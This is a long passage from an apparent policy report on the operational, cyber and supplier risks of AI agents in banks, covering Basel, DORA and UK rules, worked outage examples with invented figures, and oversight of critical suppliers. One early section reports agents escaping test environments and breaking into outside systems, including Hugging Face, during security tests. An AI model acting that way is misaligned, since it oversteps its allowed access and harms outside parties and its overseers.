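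The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt this change. Regulators and international bodies stepped up their warnings after Mythos appeared, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, and experts saw it as a serious cyber security challenge for banks. They were concerned about what criminals could do with a model like it, not reporting that criminals had used it to rob a bank.

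The evidence that AI tools can find weaknesses is firmer. Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reports that banks in the United States, Europe and Japan have strengthened their defences after AI-assisted tools identified new vulnerabilities. Security teams are reviewing old systems and speeding up repairs. It is less clear how many of these weaknesses criminals could have used, or how many the banks would soon have found without AI.

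The danger became more concrete in July, when the OpenAI agent escaped from its test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the breach to its own agent. The company called the incident a "warning shot", according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026). OpenAI's agent exceeded its authority without an attacker's involvement, but Hugging Face needed the same defences against this outside agent as it would against a criminal.

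Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber security tests. In a September assessment, it said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the environment was real, and found no attempt to hide their actions.

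Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes several conditions that may have contributed. The institute had disabled some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, deliberately given the agents internet access and not told them explicitly what they must not do online. The institute has no product to sell, so its findings are hard to explain as an advertising stunt, which some commentators suggested the incidents might be.

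These tests are a poor guide to how often a bank's agent would misbehave. A bank has no reason to switch off safeguards, and few banks would ask an agent to break into anything. But a bank could easily make some of the same mistakes. It might connect a test system to a live one by accident, or fail to forbid an action because no employee would consider it.

In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", Muncaster reports. He was especially concerned about attacks on suppliers that many institutions share, and he urged firms to prepare to make repairs faster and to recover from a serious attack. He also wrote that frontier AI offered significant opportunities to strengthen defences.

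### Whether AI favours attackers

AI may help attackers more than it helps banks, for three reasons. In June the FSB noted that criminals can now attempt complex attacks that once required specialists. An attacker also needs only one exploitable flaw, while a bank has to protect everything it runs, including software that may be decades old. Finally, banks have to test a repair in case it breaks the payment system, but criminals can try a new tool without anyone's approval.

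The most important factor is how quickly a bank can fix a flaw compared with how quickly attackers can exploit it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw after it becomes public, and a bank needs 20 days to test and install the fix, leaving ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and the bank changes nothing, the bank is exposed for 17 days. If AI also makes the bank ten times faster, the bank finishes in two days, with one day to spare. But AI is unlikely to speed up every part of the bank's work. If a committee that approves changes meets once a week, the bank may miss the three-day deadline even if an AI system writes and tests the fix in an hour.

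AI tools can also find flaws faster than a bank can fix them. If the tools reveal 60 flaws a month and the bank's engineers can safely install only 40 fixes, the backlog grows by 20 a month. The bank must then choose which flaws to fix first. AI can help with that choice, but a mistake could leave the most dangerous flaw open for months.

Defenders also have advantages. A bank has records of normal activity on its network, which AI can use to spot anything unusual. It can also search its own code and settings for flaws before it launches a system, while an outsider usually cannot see them. This second advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and for software from suppliers, which the bank may be unable to inspect or repair. According to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*, Britain's authorities emphasised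 both kinds of software in their May statement and encouraged firms to use automated and AI-enabled defences that can respond about as fast as AI-driven attacks.

The best figures for defence come from the bank whose agent proposes detection rules. Its fraud losses fell, although the agent may not be the only cause. For other cyber defences, the FSB reported in June that several institutions use AI to detect threats faster and with fewer false alarms, but it gave no figures. It also noted fewer AI tools for recovering from an incident than for preventing or detecting one, so AI may help a bank stop more attacks without helping it much to recover from those that succeed.

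AI probably favours attackers for now where banks are slow to repair their systems, but it may favour defenders where repairs are fast. A large bank can employ people to run AI tools and act on the results, while smaller banks are relying on intelligence that larger ones share, according to Digital Watch. A small bank may learn about a flaw at the same time as a large one and still take weeks longer to fix it.

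Better defences at each bank may not make the whole system safer. The research initiative that worked on the Dubai regulator's paper warns in its foreword that actions which protect one institution can together spread disruption to others. If 30 banks disconnect from a payment company because they suspect an attacker has got into it, each has made a sensible choice, but customers of all 30 may be unable to pay their bills.

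## Keeping critical services running when an agent fails

Testing, human approval and cyber defences make an agent less likely to fail. Operational resilience rules assume that something will fail anyway, and they require a bank to limit the harm to customers and markets, whatever the cause.

### The Basel principles and the national rules

The Basel Committee (2021) published the international version of this idea, its principles on operational resilience, in March 2021. FSI's *Principles for operational resilience* (2022), a summary by an institute that trains supervisors, traces them to banks' experience of Covid-19 and their increased dependence on outside suppliers. The current text, the Basel Committee's *Operational resilience* (2026), says a bank should assume that disruptions will occur and decide how much disruption it would accept in a range of "severe but plausible scenarios".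 The principles are guidelines, so the Committee does not formally assess whether countries have adopted them, although it does so for capital standards.

The Committee's principles are the closest thing to a common source for national rules, but the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had proposed a similar approach in 2018 and published their final rules two days before the principles came out. The EU's DORA, which has applied since January 2025, covers only technology-related disruption but sets out more detailed duties to test systems and report incidents.

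### How a British bank applies the rules

The British rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within the limits they set themselves. A bank first identifies its "important business services", which are services to people outside the bank whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers, or threaten the bank's soundness or the financial system. One example is sending payments. If the bank holds a suspicious payment until someone clears the compliance alert, the payment service depends on alert clearing, even though alert clearing is not itself an important business service because no customer buys it. Most agents will probably come under the rules indirectly, because they do work that an important business service depends on.

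The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information behind each service. Banks already find this hard, especially where suppliers are involved, according to the Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026), a survey of 16 jurisdictions about accidental technology failures. An agent makes it harder because it chooses its tools as it works. If it consults an outside company register in one case out of 50, the bank may not learn that it depends on the register until the register goes down. The agent's logs are therefore a better basis for the map than its design documents.

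Next, the bank sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the most disruption it can allow. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the bank can add other measures, such as the number of payments held up. Because the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) have different aims, one service may have two tolerances.

The bank tests whether it could stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA's guidance suggests scenarios such as corrupted data, absent staff, failed suppliers and lost technology. The Basel Committee found that some banks had moved their full workload to a backup site for a week or longer, and others had tested their staff with unannounced, unscripted failures. A bank could test its dependence on an agent similarly, by switching the agent off for part of its work on an ordinary day.

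If a test shows that the bank would breach a tolerance, it has to fix the weakness, for example by paying for a backup system. It records all this in a self-assessment that its board approves and its regulators can ask to see. When a serious incident happens, the bank must tell the regulators promptly and use what it learns to improve its plans.

### An outage with and without a fallback

The figures in this example are invented. A bank screens payments for links to people under sanctions and holds each suspicious payment until its alert is cleared. Every day 40,000 alerts arrive, spread evenly over 24 hours, and an agent clears them all. If the agent stopped, staff could clear 4,000 a day. The bank has decided to allow a backlog of at most 60,000 held payments.

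The time until the bank breaches its tolerance is the tolerated backlog divided by the backlog's daily growth:

60,000 ÷ (40,000 − 4,000) ≈ 1.7 days, or 40 hours.

| Fallback during the outage | Alerts cleared a day | Time until the backlog reaches 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff | 4,000 | 1.7 days |
| Twice as many staff | 8,000 | 1.9 days |
| Existing staff and a rule-based system that clears half the alerts | 24,000 | 3.75 days |
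| Twice as many staff and the rule-based system | 28,000 | 5 days |
| Existing staff and a second supplier's agent, ready after 12 hours | 4,000, then 34,000 | 7.5 days |

Doubling the staff gives the bank only five more hours, because people do so little of the work, while the simpler system gives it two more days. That system might release a payment if the recipient shares a name with a sanctioned person but has a different date of birth. It will misjudge some cases that the agent would have got right, and sanctions law still applies during an outage, so the bank needs to decide in advance which alerts the system may clear.

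A second supplier helps most, provided that the same fault does not stop both agents, as it might if both run on the same foundation model. How quickly the second agent starts also matters. If it took 36 hours instead of 12, the backlog would be 54,000 by then and the bank would breach its tolerance after two and a half days. Banks have had trouble switching to backups. The Basel Committee describes cases in which a mechanism for rerouting traffic did not work as intended, and others in which badly configured backup connections delayed recovery.

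The bank remains vulnerable after the agent is back in service. If the backlog has reached 60,000 and the agent can clear only the 40,000 alerts that arrive each day, staff clearing 4,000 a day need 15 days to eliminate the backlog. If a second outage began after a week, 32,000 payments would already be waiting, and the bank would breach its tolerance in about 19 hours. An agent with some spare capacity would make the recovery much shorter.

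Counting held payments also gives a late magazine subscription the same weight as a late house purchase. Staff who can clear only a tenth of the alerts can still prevent much of the harm if the bank has decided beforehand which payments to clear first.

### Testing and reporting under DORA

DORA requires banks to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Banks that authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. A yearly test is a weak check on an agent whose supplier may change the underlying model several times between tests.

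The bank judges how serious an incident is by factors such as the number of customers affected, how long it lasts, any loss of data and the cost. It must send its supervisor a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after learning of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

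Suppose the bank in the example is in the EU and its agent stops at 9 a.m. on a Monday. If the bank notices at once and recognises the incident as major that day, its supervisor will hear by 9 a.m. on Tuesday at the latest, when the backlog is 36,000. The supervisor then has at least 16 hours to ask questions, or to check whether other banks have the same problem, before the bank would breach its tolerance at 1 a.m. on Wednesday.

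Incident reporting works less well when an agent keeps running but makes bad decisions. In the jurisdictions the Basel Committee surveyed, the most common criteria for reporting were the length of the outage, the importance of the systems affected, data loss and the sensitivity of leaked information. An agent may wrongly release payments without causing an outage or losing or leaking any data. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a bank's systems and harms its data or services. A bank could plausibly argue that an agent that ran normally but made bad decisions did not compromise the security of its systems.

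### When the agent keeps running but acts wrongly

If a supplier's update raised the error rate of the invented bank's agent from 0.2% to 2%, and every error was a payment it should not have released, the agent would release 800 such payments a day. No backlog would form, so the bank would remain comfortably within its impact tolerance. If nobody noticed for ten days, the bank would have to recheck 400,000 decisions to find about 8,000 mistakes. This would take 100 days for staff who can handle 4,000 alerts a day, and much of the money would be unrecoverable.

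The bank could set a second tolerance for wrong decisions. If it allowed up to 2,400 wrong releases, it would have to catch the fault within three days. Staff might recheck a random 200 decisions a day and raise the alarm if they find three or more errors. At the normal error rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every four months. If reviewers spot every mistake, the check would have about a 75% chance of raising the alarm on the first day after the faulty update, and about a 99% chance of doing so by the third.

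But stopping the faulty agent starts the outage the bank was trying to avoid. The 40 hours begin, and the same staff must recheck old decisions as well as clear new alerts. A manager may be tempted to leave the agent running. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described kill switches that hand work from the AI to people in stages, which would make the choice easier. For instance, the bank could let the agent continue with payments under £200 and send the rest to staff.

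### Actions and updates that a bank cannot undo

Technology teams often recover from a failure by restoring an earlier state, but restoring a database does not bring back a payment that has left the bank. Restarting an agent can also do further damage, because an agent that sent a payment but stopped before recording it may send it again. The FSB described a similar mistake in its June draft, where an agent acting on a faulty output from a language model might duplicate tasks or carry them out in the wrong order. A bank can prevent repeat payments by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system refuse any reference it has already received.

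Changes that staff make without proper approval, review or care are the most frequently cited cause of failures in the Basel Committee survey, with eight jurisdictions naming them among the main causes. The usual protection is to roll back to the previous version. In 13 of the 15 jurisdictions that answered the question, banks require a documented and tested rollback plan, at least for riskier changes. A bank can restore its own instructions to an agent and the tools the agent uses, but it can't restore a foundation model that the supplier has withdrawn.

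Bankers told the Basel Committee that when they cannot roll back to an earlier version, some "roll forward", keeping the new version in use while they repair it, and others accept the flaw for a time, with management's approval and closer monitoring. Either approach is riskier with an agent than with ordinary software, because changing an agent's instructions to fix one kind of mistake may cause another, and the bank would have to test the repair while the agent was handling live payments.

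Introducing the new version gradually is safer. The survey describes banks that release an update to a small group of users first, or run it alongside the old version on a copy of real work. If the invented bank sent 1% of its alerts to the updated agent, the faulty update would wrongly release eight payments a day instead of 800. A gradual introduction requires the supplier to keep both versions available for a while, which a bank would need to secure in its contract.

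### Staff who can no longer take over

Many fallback plans ultimately rely on people doing the work by hand. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that a bank's plan for losing an AI supplier might include continuing the service manually. The FSB called in October for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. That oversight also requires people who know the work well enough to correct the agent. If an agent has done the work for three years, the bank may no longer have enough people with that knowledge.

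There is little direct evidence from banks on how fast such skills fade. In medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of cases before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

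The evidence from pilots is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly survived long reliance on automation, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position. Banks have reason to worry because judging whether a payment is suspicious is more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand.

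In the outage example, the bank would breach its tolerance only slightly sooner if its staff worked more slowly. If lack of practice cut their output from 4,000 alerts a day to 2,400, the breach would come after 1.6 days instead of 1.7. Poor judgement would do more damage, because the staff have to decide which payments are urgent and whether the agent has gone wrong.

The Basel Committee found shortages of people who can program in COBOL, a decades-old language that older bank systems still use. To avoid a similar shortage of people who can clear alerts, a bank could have each employee spend one day a fortnight clearing ordinary alerts without seeing the agent's answer. This takes some working time, but it also lets the bank regularly compare its staff with its agent.

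### What authorities said about recovery in 2026

Authorities paid more attention to recovery as the year went on, mostly because they were concerned about attacks. In May the Basel Committee (2026) noted that malicious use of frontier models might materially change the speed and scale of cyber incidents, and said it would keep monitoring developments. At the same meeting it approved its survey of technology failures without malicious causes, in which AI appears mainly as a tool that helps banks predict and detect faults. In both discussions, the Committee gave little attention to the risk of a bank's own agent making harmful decisions without an attacker.

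In its June draft, the FSB described institutions that include AI risks in their scenario tests to keep critical operations within their tolerances, and encouraged them to explore joint tests with AI suppliers.

By October, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks directly to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Three unnamed people said officials feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank described similar worries about major damage within six months. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than a published policy, but the account is consistent with the European Central Bank's public demand for cyber security plans and FSB chair Andrew Bailey's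 advice in August to prepare for recovery from a serious attack.

### Whether agents need scenarios of their own

Operational resilience rules partly support GFMA's preference for general principles that apply to any technology. A limit of 60,000 held payments applies whatever stops the agent. A bank that relies on an agent for 40,000 decisions a day can hardly claim to have tested its payment service if it has never considered losing the agent. Prescribed scenarios could even do harm if banks rehearsed those and stopped thinking about others.

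The weakness in this argument is that banks choose their own scenarios and tend to choose failures they already know. The Basel Committee lists network failures, power cuts, data recovery problems and absent staff among the usual tests. In most of these, something or someone becomes unavailable. Britain's shared library of scenarios gained one about agents in 2026, but it involves a criminal's agents rather than a bank's own. The survey also found that some real recoveries took longer because the bank's written procedures did not cover the failure, so the failures a bank plans for can affect how quickly it recovers.

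The two positions can be reconciled, since the FCA already combines a general duty with a list of suggested scenarios. Authorities or industry groups could add a few scenarios about agents without creating a new obligation.

| Possible scenario | What the bank would learn |
|---|---|
| The agent stops for three days | Whether staff and backup systems can keep the service within its tolerance |
| The agent makes bad decisions for ten days before anyone notices | How the bank would detect the fault and recheck past decisions |
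| A supplier's update goes wrong and the old version is gone | Whether the bank can limit the agent's work while it repairs it |
| The agent restarts with 500 payments half finished | Whether anything prevents it from paying twice |

Scenarios would not fully solve the problem of an agent that keeps running while it acts wrongly, because a test needs a limit to test against. British rules require every tolerance to include a length of time and leave other measures to the bank. A bank that measures only time could release 8,000 payments by mistake during the ten-day scenario and still pass. Where an agent does most of the work behind a service, regulators should also ask for a limit on wrong decisions, which the rules already allow a bank to set.

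## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

A bank whose agent stops working may need an earlier version of the model, spare computing power and an explanation of what went wrong, and it usually depends on other companies for all three. Suppliers already account for many failures of ordinary technology. European authorities attributed about a third of ICT failures to third parties in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

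### The chain behind one agent

Suppose a bank buys its disputes agent from a software vendor. The vendor writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the bank's systems, but rents the foundation model from a developer. The developer runs the model in a cloud provider's data centres, on chips from a chip maker. A fault at any of these companies could stop the agent.

| Supplier | What it provides | Does the bank have a contract with it? | What the bank can usually see |
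|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The agent and its tools | Yes | Test results, release notes and logs |
| Model developer | The foundation model | Usually not, because the vendor has the contract | Published documents about the model |
| Cloud provider | The computers that run the model | Not for this service | Security certificates and notices of outages |
| Chip maker | Processors | No | Almost nothing |

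A bank can shorten its AI supply chain by renting a model directly from the developer, or from a cloud provider that resells several developers' models. This gives it a contract with the developer or a company closer to the developer, but the bank then has to build and test the agent itself.

A bank can also depend on the same company in two ways. If it keeps its backup records with the cloud provider that runs its AI vendor's model, one outage could stop the agent and cut off the backup. The bank will not discover this from its own contracts, because the vendor chose where to run the model.

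A bank can come to depend on AI without buying any. For example, its document software supplier might add a feature that sends letters to an outside model for summarising. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) described large international banks that read vendors' release notes to find new AI features they have not approved. The FSB also suggested asking AI providers how they have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. A software vendor may be unable to answer for the model's developer, and a small bank has little chance of getting an answer from the developer directly.

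### What a bank must do about its suppliers

A bank stays responsible for work that it pays someone else to do. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) applies this to a supplier relationship from the first assessment to the end of the contract. Nine of its 12 principles are for banks and three are for supervisors. The principles are not binding, unlike DORA's duties on suppliers.

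The FSB's twelfth practice builds on existing rules of this kind. In the June draft, the FSB asked institutions to focus on performance, transparency, data quality, supply chain and concentration risks, and business continuity. DIGIT's summary of the final version lists much the same concerns.

Before a bank signs a contract with a supplier, DORA requires it to investigate the supplier, decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, and consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. The bank must also consider whether it already relies on that supplier or a closely connected one. For an agent, the bank should also ask which foundation model it uses, in case the bank's backup agent runs on the same one.

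Where a service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. Banks can commission these audits jointly. If 20 banks split the cost of a hypothetical €400,000 audit equally, each would pay €20,000, and the supplier would receive one team of inspectors instead of 20. But auditors can check who has access to a data centre much more easily than they can predict how a model will treat an unusual dispute.

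**Notice of changes.** For the same important services, the supplier must tell the bank about developments that could materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed. A supplier might argue that a routine model update doesn't qualify. The bank can avoid this dispute by listing in the contract the changes that require notice, such as a new model version or a new tool. The contract can also set a notice period long enough for retesting. If a bank has 3,000 test cases that each take six minutes to judge, ten employees working six hours a day would need five days, so one day's notice would be too short.

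DORA requires the contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract an important service and on what conditions. More detailed EU rules from 2025 give the bank time to assess a material change of subcontractor and the right to object. If the vendor wanted to replace the agent's model with a cheaper one, the bank could object, and could end the contract if the vendor went ahead anyway. However, the right to end the contract is of little use if the bank has no alternative supplier.

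The bank must have an exit plan that lets it leave a supplier of an important service without interrupting its own business. The FSB suggested in June that, as well as a manual fallback, a bank might arrange another provider and make sure it can take its data when it leaves. For an agent, the bank should also keep its test cases, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another and the same tests can be used to check.

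A bank often cannot get all the information it wants. The FSB's draft described several sources that may help. They include model cards, which summarize a model's data, uses and limitations in a standard format, and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an outside audit of how a company manages AI. The FSB acknowledged that these are rarely tailored to finance. A model card may describe what a model can do but not how a bank could safely connect it to a payment system. The FSB suggested that banks, authorities and developers jointly write versions for the financial sector.

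Where the gaps remain, the FSB advised banks to compensate by testing the product more, overseeing it more closely or using it only for low-risk work. If none of these is enough, it advised them to consider not using the product. It also mentioned indemnities, promises to cover certain losses. An indemnity may eventually repay a bank for wrong refunds, but it cannot keep the disputes service running.

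### What AI developers agree to in practice

Banks and developers usually keep their negotiated contracts confidential, so the evidence on terms is patchy. The FSB's June case study supports GFMA's complaint about developers' secrecy. It described international banks that often lack details of a supplier's model, its training data and how it uses the bank's own data. These banks have a standard procedure for handling incomplete disclosures.

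Developers and cloud providers disclose more about when they will retire a model. In its published policy in 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, while Amazon promised at least six months' notice for models on its Bedrock service. A bank could therefore get a promise of more notice from a reseller than from the developer. Sixty days is enough to retest one agent but may not be enough to retest 40 agents.

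The large cloud companies have dealt with bank regulation for years, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer standard contract terms written for DORA. Specialist model developers have had less time to adapt. A global bank can probably negotiate for what it needs, while a small one has to accept the standard terms or buy through a vendor that has negotiated better ones.

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure mandatory. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give technical information to companies that build AI systems on those models. When a bank buys a finished agent, this information goes to the vendor, so the bank's contract should require the vendor to pass it on.

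### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

Suppose five vendors each supply 20% of banks' agents. Four of them rent the same foundation model and the fifth uses another, but both models run on the same provider's cloud.

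| Level | Market shares | Calculation | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendors | Five with 20% | 5 × 20² | 2,000 | 5 |
| Foundation models | 80% and 20% | 80² + 20² | 6,800 | About 1.5 |
| Cloud providers | 100% | 100² | 10,000 | 1 |

An authority that looked only at vendors would see five competitors, although a fault in one model could stop 80% of the agents.

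The same problem can undermine a single bank's plan to use a second vendor as a backup. If each vendor's agent is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each agent's downtime comes from faults in a model they share, both will be down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, which is roughly 50 times as long.

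The score depends on what is counted. A model that accounts for 20% of banks' spending might handle 90% of their payments. The score also doesn't show how quickly banks could switch suppliers. A market that scores 6,800 is more concentrated than one that scores 2,000, but it may be safer if all its banks have a tested alternative and none in the other market do.

Authorities often lack the data to calculate even a rough score. The FSB's October 2025 report on monitoring AI looked at recent developments that could affect institutions' reliance on a few providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A-Team Insight describes the report as offering a menu of indicators in six areas. Four of them match the vulnerabilities that the FSB identified in 2024, and the other two are how widely firms have adopted AI and the use of AI for fraud or disinformation.

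The FSB encouraged authorities to use public information, such as patent filings, job advertisements and technology spending, alongside surveys and conversations with firms. It also advised them to collect data through existing reports where possible, to avoid duplication. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), dependence on suppliers was one of the areas the FSB found particularly hard to monitor because data were limited.

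Most authorities rely mainly on surveys of the firms they regulate, A-Team Insight notes, so their findings depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the invented market, an authority that asked banks only who supplies their agents would calculate the score of 2,000. To arrive at 6,800, it would also have to ask which model each agent runs on, and some banks would have to ask their vendors. Job advertisements and patents may show that a bank is investing in AI, but they are unlikely to show which supplier's model would stop the bank's payments if it failed.

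Regulators will get better data on banks' technology suppliers. DORA requires each bank to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors, and to report it to the authorities. In Britain, new rules on reporting incidents and third parties take effect on 18 March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The law firm expects the reports to help British regulators identify suppliers that need direct oversight.

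### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

Banks cannot solve concentration by themselves because each chooses a supplier without knowing how many others have chosen it. Some authorities therefore oversee the most important suppliers directly. The EU gives this job to its three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets.

They begin with the banks' registers of contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assess each candidate against four criteria:

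- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the institutions that rely on it are
- how far those institutions use it, directly or through subcontractors, for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The third criterion matters most for AI because it lets the authorities consider a model developer's role even when banks have contracts only with software vendors.

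A supplier that meets the criteria receives a notice and has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. One of the three authorities then becomes its lead overseer, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. The overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. For example, it might recommend that a developer keep an old model available for longer after each update.

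The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. A hypothetical supplier with a turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, could be charged up to €2 million a day, or up to about €364 million over six months.

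The overseer cannot impose this penalty on a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. It can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat becomes less credible as concentration grows. If 80% of banks' agents ran on one model, ordering the banks to stop using it would cause much of the disruption that the oversight is meant to prevent.

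The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. The 19 companies include cloud providers, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them.

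Several of these companies are based in the United States. The list includes some of their EU subsidiaries, but European authorities may still have limited control over cloud providers, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). A European subsidiary can answer questions and sign contracts, while engineers and executives elsewhere decide how the service works.

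### How Britain and the United States do it

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, generally after a recommendation from the financial regulators. It can designate a supplier if disruption to that supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) expected each decision to take about six months from the recommendation.

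The British regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover one company each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the four companies, but only for services important to the whole financial sector.

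The suppliers must follow six rules similar to the broad principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. They must also manage risks to their important services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during a serious incident. Unlike the EU's overseers, British regulators can make binding rules for these suppliers and give them directions. They cannot fine a supplier that disobeys, but they can publicly censure it, or restrict or forbid its services to financial firms.

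The United States has no formal list, but it has a much older law, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. If a bank pays another company to do certain work, the banking agencies can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the service within 30 days. Examiners have used this power on cloud companies. In 2019, for instance, Federal Reserve staff inspected an Amazon facility in Virginia.

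The Act covers "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A disputes agent does clerical work, so its vendor probably falls within the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a developer that only rents a general-purpose model to that vendor. The developer could argue that it provides no banking service, and an agency could reply that the vendor's service consists largely of the developer's model.

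| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | Three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury | Banking agencies, without formal designation |
| First list | 19 companies, November 2025 | Four companies, July 2026 | None |
| Main powers | Inspections and recommendations | Inspections, binding rules and directions | Examination of work done for banks |
| Strongest measures | Daily penalties for obstruction; orders to banks to stop using a service | Censure; a ban on supplying financial firms | Action over the services that examiners find unsafe, often through the banks that use them |

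Europe and Britain have agreed to share information about the suppliers they both oversee. This should spare companies some duplicate questions and may help authorities notice when a problem in one country is about to spread to another.

### AI developers remain outside, mostly

No dedicated model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the EU's list in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The first British designations did not include one either.

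Some of the companies on both lists also develop models. Google makes Gemini and sells it to banks through Google Cloud, so its European overseer could ask about Gemini as part of a wider inquiry. The listed cloud companies also resell other developers' models. An overseer can learn how Amazon keeps such a model available, but it has no direct authority over the developer that decides to change or retire the model.

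At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the EU's designation criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, although there was no timetable. DORA allows suppliers to apply for designation without waiting for the authorities to act.

In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury has so far designated only cloud providers. It told the committee that it expects more designations, but only of a small number of suppliers. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, has said that the government may eventually need to consider designating specific AI firms.

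The authorities have a reasonable case for waiting. The criteria for designating a supplier depend on whether banks use it for important functions, and few banks seem to let agents run those functions yet. But banks can expand what an agent does faster than an authority can designate its supplier. If British regulators recommended a developer for designation on the day banks began to rely on its model for payments, about six months would probably pass before oversight started.

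### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal came two days after the FSB published its draft advice on exit plans and gave banks an occasion to test such plans.

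Most plans for losing a supplier are designed for bankruptcy, technical failure or a commercial decision to retire a product. In this case Anthropic was still in business and its other models remained available, but a government order overrode the notice period customers expected. A contract cannot oblige a supplier to break the law, so a bank that relied on 60 days' notice had no protection.

It is unclear how many banks used the two models for important work. The effect was probably modest, since banks tend to test new models at length before giving them such work, and many of their agents run on older models. The effect on a bank that had already switched would have depended on its preparations.

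Suppose a bank's agent runs on one of the withdrawn models and handles 400 disputes a day. Ten employees could together handle 100 a day by hand, but if the bank needed to test a replacement, the same ten would have to spend five days judging the results.

| Replacement | Time until it is working | Disputes waiting by then |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same developer, already tested | 1 day | 300 |
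| Another developer's model, already tested | 2 days | 600 |
| Another developer's model, not yet tested | 5 days | 2,000 |
| None, so staff work by hand until the model returns | 19 days | 5,700 |

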